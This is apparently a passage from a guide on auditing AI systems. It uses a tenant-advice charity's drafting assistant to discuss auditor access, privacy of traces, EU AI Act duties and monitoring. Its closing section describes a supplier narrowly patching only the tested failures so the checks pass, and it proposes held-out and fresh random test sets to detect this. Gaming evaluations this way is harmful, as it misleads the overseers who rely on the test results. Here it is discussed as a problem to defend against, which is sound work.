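Access was one of the problems practitioners mentioned most often. One auditor from a civil society group complained that companies usually admit only people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Auditors who collect data without permission can face retaliation. In 2021, for example, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying its advertising with data that users had donated. One journalist still preferred working from outside, because people experience a system's outputs, not its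 code.

These findings are limited because the researchers recruited practitioners through their own networks, mostly in North America, and searched for tools mainly in English. They stopped adding tools in September 2023, so the counts leave out most of the language-model tools in this report. The number of tools in a category also doesn't measure how good they are or how many people use them.

#### Asking a question without seeing the data

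Some of the access problem is technical. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* compares three ways a company can give an auditor access. It can publish its data, which exposes private information. It can invite the auditor to a secure site, which is slow and expensive. Or it can offer an interface that limits the auditor to certain questions.

OpenMined proposes a fourth way. The data's owner gives the auditor made-up records in the same format as the real ones. The auditor uses them to write a program that answers a question, then sends the program to the owner. If the owner approves, the program runs on the real records and the auditor receives only the answer.

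Twenty charities could use this method to count wrong notice periods. Each would run the same program on its own traces and share only the number of lodger enquiries and the number of failures. This protects privacy, but an owner can refuse an embarrassing question, so the auditor isn't independent unless a contract or a law limits the owner's right to refuse. OpenMined is also promoting its own software, and its article presents a design, not evidence from completed audits.

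The EU AI Act sets independence rules for the outside bodies that assess certain high-risk systems. Article 31, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the amended Act, requires these bodies to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It also bars them from consultancy that conflicts with their independence. These rules don't cover someone who checks the charity's drafts, but the director can still ask who pays the auditor and whether the auditor also sells fixes for the problems it finds.

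### How companies involve users

Companies can also ask users to examine their systems, as Twitter did in 2021 with a contest to find biases in its photo cropping. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* studies this practice through interviews with 12 practitioners from nine technology companies. The researchers also worked with them to design an ideal user report and two auditing processes, one led by developers and one by users.

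The practitioners had three main reasons to involve users: to understand how people experience harmful behaviour, to find problems their own teams had overlooked, and to gather evidence to win support for fairness work within their companies. The last reason suggests that even employees who know about a problem may need outside evidence before their company acts.

The practitioners also described many obstacles. It was hard to recruit people with relevant experience and to guide them without passing on the team's own blind spots. A majority vote could hide the bias an audit was meant to reveal. Inside their companies, practitioners faced concerns about publicity, privacy and the law, as well as profit motives that worked against protecting marginalised groups. When a company runs such an audit, people with these concerns decide what to do with the evidence users supply. All 12 practitioners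 had already tried involving users, so the study doesn't cover companies with no interest in doing so.

Since the study came out in 2023, *WeAudit* has shown how users could write more structured reports, and developers have begun to offer tools such as Anthropic's skill-creator, whose users see the results first.

Incentives seem to have changed less. In 2025 the US standards institute NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in use. About 200 outside experts attended, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. According to Rao and colleagues, participants still complained that organisations have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. One warned that people tend to ignore automatic requests for feedback, or answer only when they are unhappy. These opinions don't show how common each problem is, but they suggest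 that better forms alone won't make companies act on what users find.

### What traces reveal about clients and staff

Whoever runs the tool will often need full traces. An adviser can't tell whether a draft left out a court hearing without reading the tenant's email, which may also mention an illness, a debt or a violent partner. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that organisations can't legally share without consent.

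Traces can also show how each adviser works. If they include edits, a manager can see how long an adviser spent on a reply and which of the assistant's mistakes she let through. The manager could easily misjudge advisers from these figures, because some receive more wrong drafts than others. Suppose the assistant gets 10 of one adviser's 100 drafts wrong, and he catches 6 of them, or 60%. Another adviser handles only lodgers, for whom the assistant gets 45 of 100 drafts wrong, and she catches 33, or 73%. She lets 12 wrong drafts through and he lets 4 through, so she could seem three times as careless even though she catches a larger share of the mistakes.

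If advisers expect such figures to count against them, they have a reason to hide mistakes or use an AI system on a personal account. Workshop participants told NIST that they already had trouble monitoring AI because they didn't know who was using which systems, including on personal devices. An employer that uses diagnostic results to rank staff could end up with worse data about the AI system.

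#### Four protections and what they cost

| Protection | How it works | What the charity loses |
|---|---|---|
| Local processing | The tool runs on the charity's own computers | The supplier's help, and perhaps the most capable AI judges |
| Removing identifying details | Software or a person replaces names, addresses and other details | Details that may explain the failure |
| Group-level reporting | Readers see totals for a team or a type of enquiry | Rare failures, and the evidence behind a total |
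| User-controlled deletion | The adviser can remove a trace before others see it | A representative sample |

Local processing keeps tenants' emails away from outsiders, but it doesn't protect advisers from their employer. To protect them, the tool would have to run on the advisers' computers or accounts and let them decide what to share.

Removing details can hide the failure. If software replaces every date with the word "date", nobody can tell when the assistant gets a date wrong, as it did when it put 13 March for the letter of 3 March. The charity could instead move all the dates in a trace forward by 40 days. The letter would then be dated 12 April and the deadline would be 26 April, still 14 days later. But this could move an enquiry past a change in the law and make a correct notice period look wrong.

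Removing names may not be enough either. Everyone in a small town may know the only tenant who lives on a houseboat with three children. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning from research on AI agents that timestamps and activity details could help outsiders identify a user.

Totals can also reveal individual advisers' mistakes. Suppose a report shows that the team let 14 wrong drafts through, and the total falls to 5 when a manager filters out enquiries about repairs. If only one adviser handles repairs, the other 9 were hers. The charity could hide any total based on fewer than, say, three advisers or ten enquiries, but then the five houseboat enquiries a year would never appear. Rao and colleagues cite work that describes this problem as a trade-off between privacy and *granularity*, or level of detail.

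Deletion gives users the most control, and MonitrLLM's participants could remove their reports at any time. But deletions can distort a failure rate. If 40 of 400 drafts are wrong, and advisers delete half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the others, 20 failures remain among 344 drafts. The failure rate then appears to be about 6% rather than 10%. The tool could at least show how many traces users deleted, which would warn readers that the rate may be too low.

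No single protection is enough, so the charity should decide separately what each reader needs:

| Reader | What she or it should receive |
|---|---|
| The adviser who sent the reply | Her own traces and the tool's verdicts on them, before anyone else |
| Other advisers | Failure patterns, with examples that don't identify anyone |
| The director | Totals by type of enquiry and severity, not by adviser |
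| The supplier | Failed traces without personal details, and the right answer for each |
| Other charities | The pattern, the number of enquiries checked and the number of failures |
| A tenant who received wrong advice | A prompt correction |

The tenant is the easiest to forget, because she doesn't use the tool and may never learn that it exists. If a failure affects her, she must get a correction, so someone at the charity must be able to identify her. Thorough anonymisation would make this impossible, so the charity should keep a record of which tenant each trace belongs to, restrict access to that record, and leave it out of everything it shares. The charity should also promise in writing not to use the findings to rank its staff.

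### What the EU AI Act requires

An organisation in the EU can't decide all of this itself. The EU AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a *deployer*, and the company that puts the system on the market its *provider*. The deployer's main duties apply to *high-risk* systems, including those for certain uses in employment, education and essential services. The charity's assistant probably isn't high-risk, since it only drafts advice. But a diagnostic tool might be if the charity used it to evaluate its advisers' performance, because it would affect their employment.

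The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out these duties. Deployers must monitor a high-risk system on the basis of its instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so an employer couldn't let its staff delete those logs at will, though it could still let them leave a trace out of a diagnostic report.

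The provider strongly influences what deployers monitor because it writes the instructions for use. If those instructions left out lodgers, a deployer could follow them carefully and still miss the most serious failures.

Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Article 26 doesn't require employers to get the workers' consent or show them the findings from monitoring the system. The European Commission's *Recital 92* adds that employers' duties under other laws to inform or consult workers still apply.

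#### What changed in 2026

These duties don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the delay is 16 months for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, and 12 months for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Osborne Clarke's edition, which marks every change, shows none in Article 26.

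The amended text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), also requires deployers of other AI systems to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a certain level. A report on where a system fails could presumably be part of these measures.

A new Article 4a lets deployers process sensitive personal data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct certain biases. They may do this only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They may not pass the data to other parties, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. If the charity used tenants' health records to find out whether drafts for disabled tenants were worse, it could tell the supplier what it found,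 but this rule wouldn't let it send the records.

Providers must monitor their high-risk systems too, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan this monitoring. The first postponed duties begin only three months later, so deployers who want to agree with a supplier on what to report may have to start without the guidance.

### When findings become targets

Suppose the charity sends the supplier all 18 wrong lodger drafts. The supplier adds an instruction to use the lodger leaflet whenever an email mentions "the family downstairs" or one of the other phrases in those enquiries. All 18 enquiries then produce correct drafts. A week later, a tenant writes that he rents "my landlady's spare room" and gets the wrong notice period, because the supplier fixed only the tested cases and not the wider failure.

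This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to control something. Participants in the NIST workshops named it as a major challenge for monitoring, along with the *streetlight effect*, the habit of looking where data is easy to get. At the charity, a program can count missing phone numbers in seconds, while an adviser has to read each lodger draft. If its bonus depended on the total, the supplier would probably start with the phone numbers. Rao and colleagues report both effects as concerns but don't measure how often they occur.

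The charity can check for a narrow repair by sending the supplier nine of the 18 failures, picked at random, and keeping back the other nine. The supplier may already have all 18 traces on its servers, but it doesn't know which others the charity has marked as wrong. After the repair, the charity reruns both groups. Suppose all nine of the enquiries it sent now pass, but only two of the nine it kept. If the repair worked equally well for both groups, such a result would occur by chance less than once in 800 times. Some drafts might have passed without the repair because the assistant's replies vary, but this affects both groups alike.

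If the charity keeps some findings back, the supplier has fewer examples from which to work out the cause. When a failure could lead to someone losing their home, the charity should send everything it has and test the repair on next month's enquiries instead. It should also describe the pattern in words, such as "anyone whose landlord lives in the same property", so the supplier doesn't have to guess it from the examples.

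Targets can distort the charity's own reporting as well. If the director praises the team for a month with few reported failures, advisers may report fewer, regardless of how often the assistant fails. A random sample, graded by someone whose work isn't under review, is harder to influence than a count of reports.

The charity should still set targets, because without one the supplier may have little reason to fix anything. It can use two sets of enquiries. A fixed set, which the supplier may see, shows whether old failures have returned. To check performance against the contract target, the charity draws new enquiries at random each month and grades them before the supplier learns which they are.
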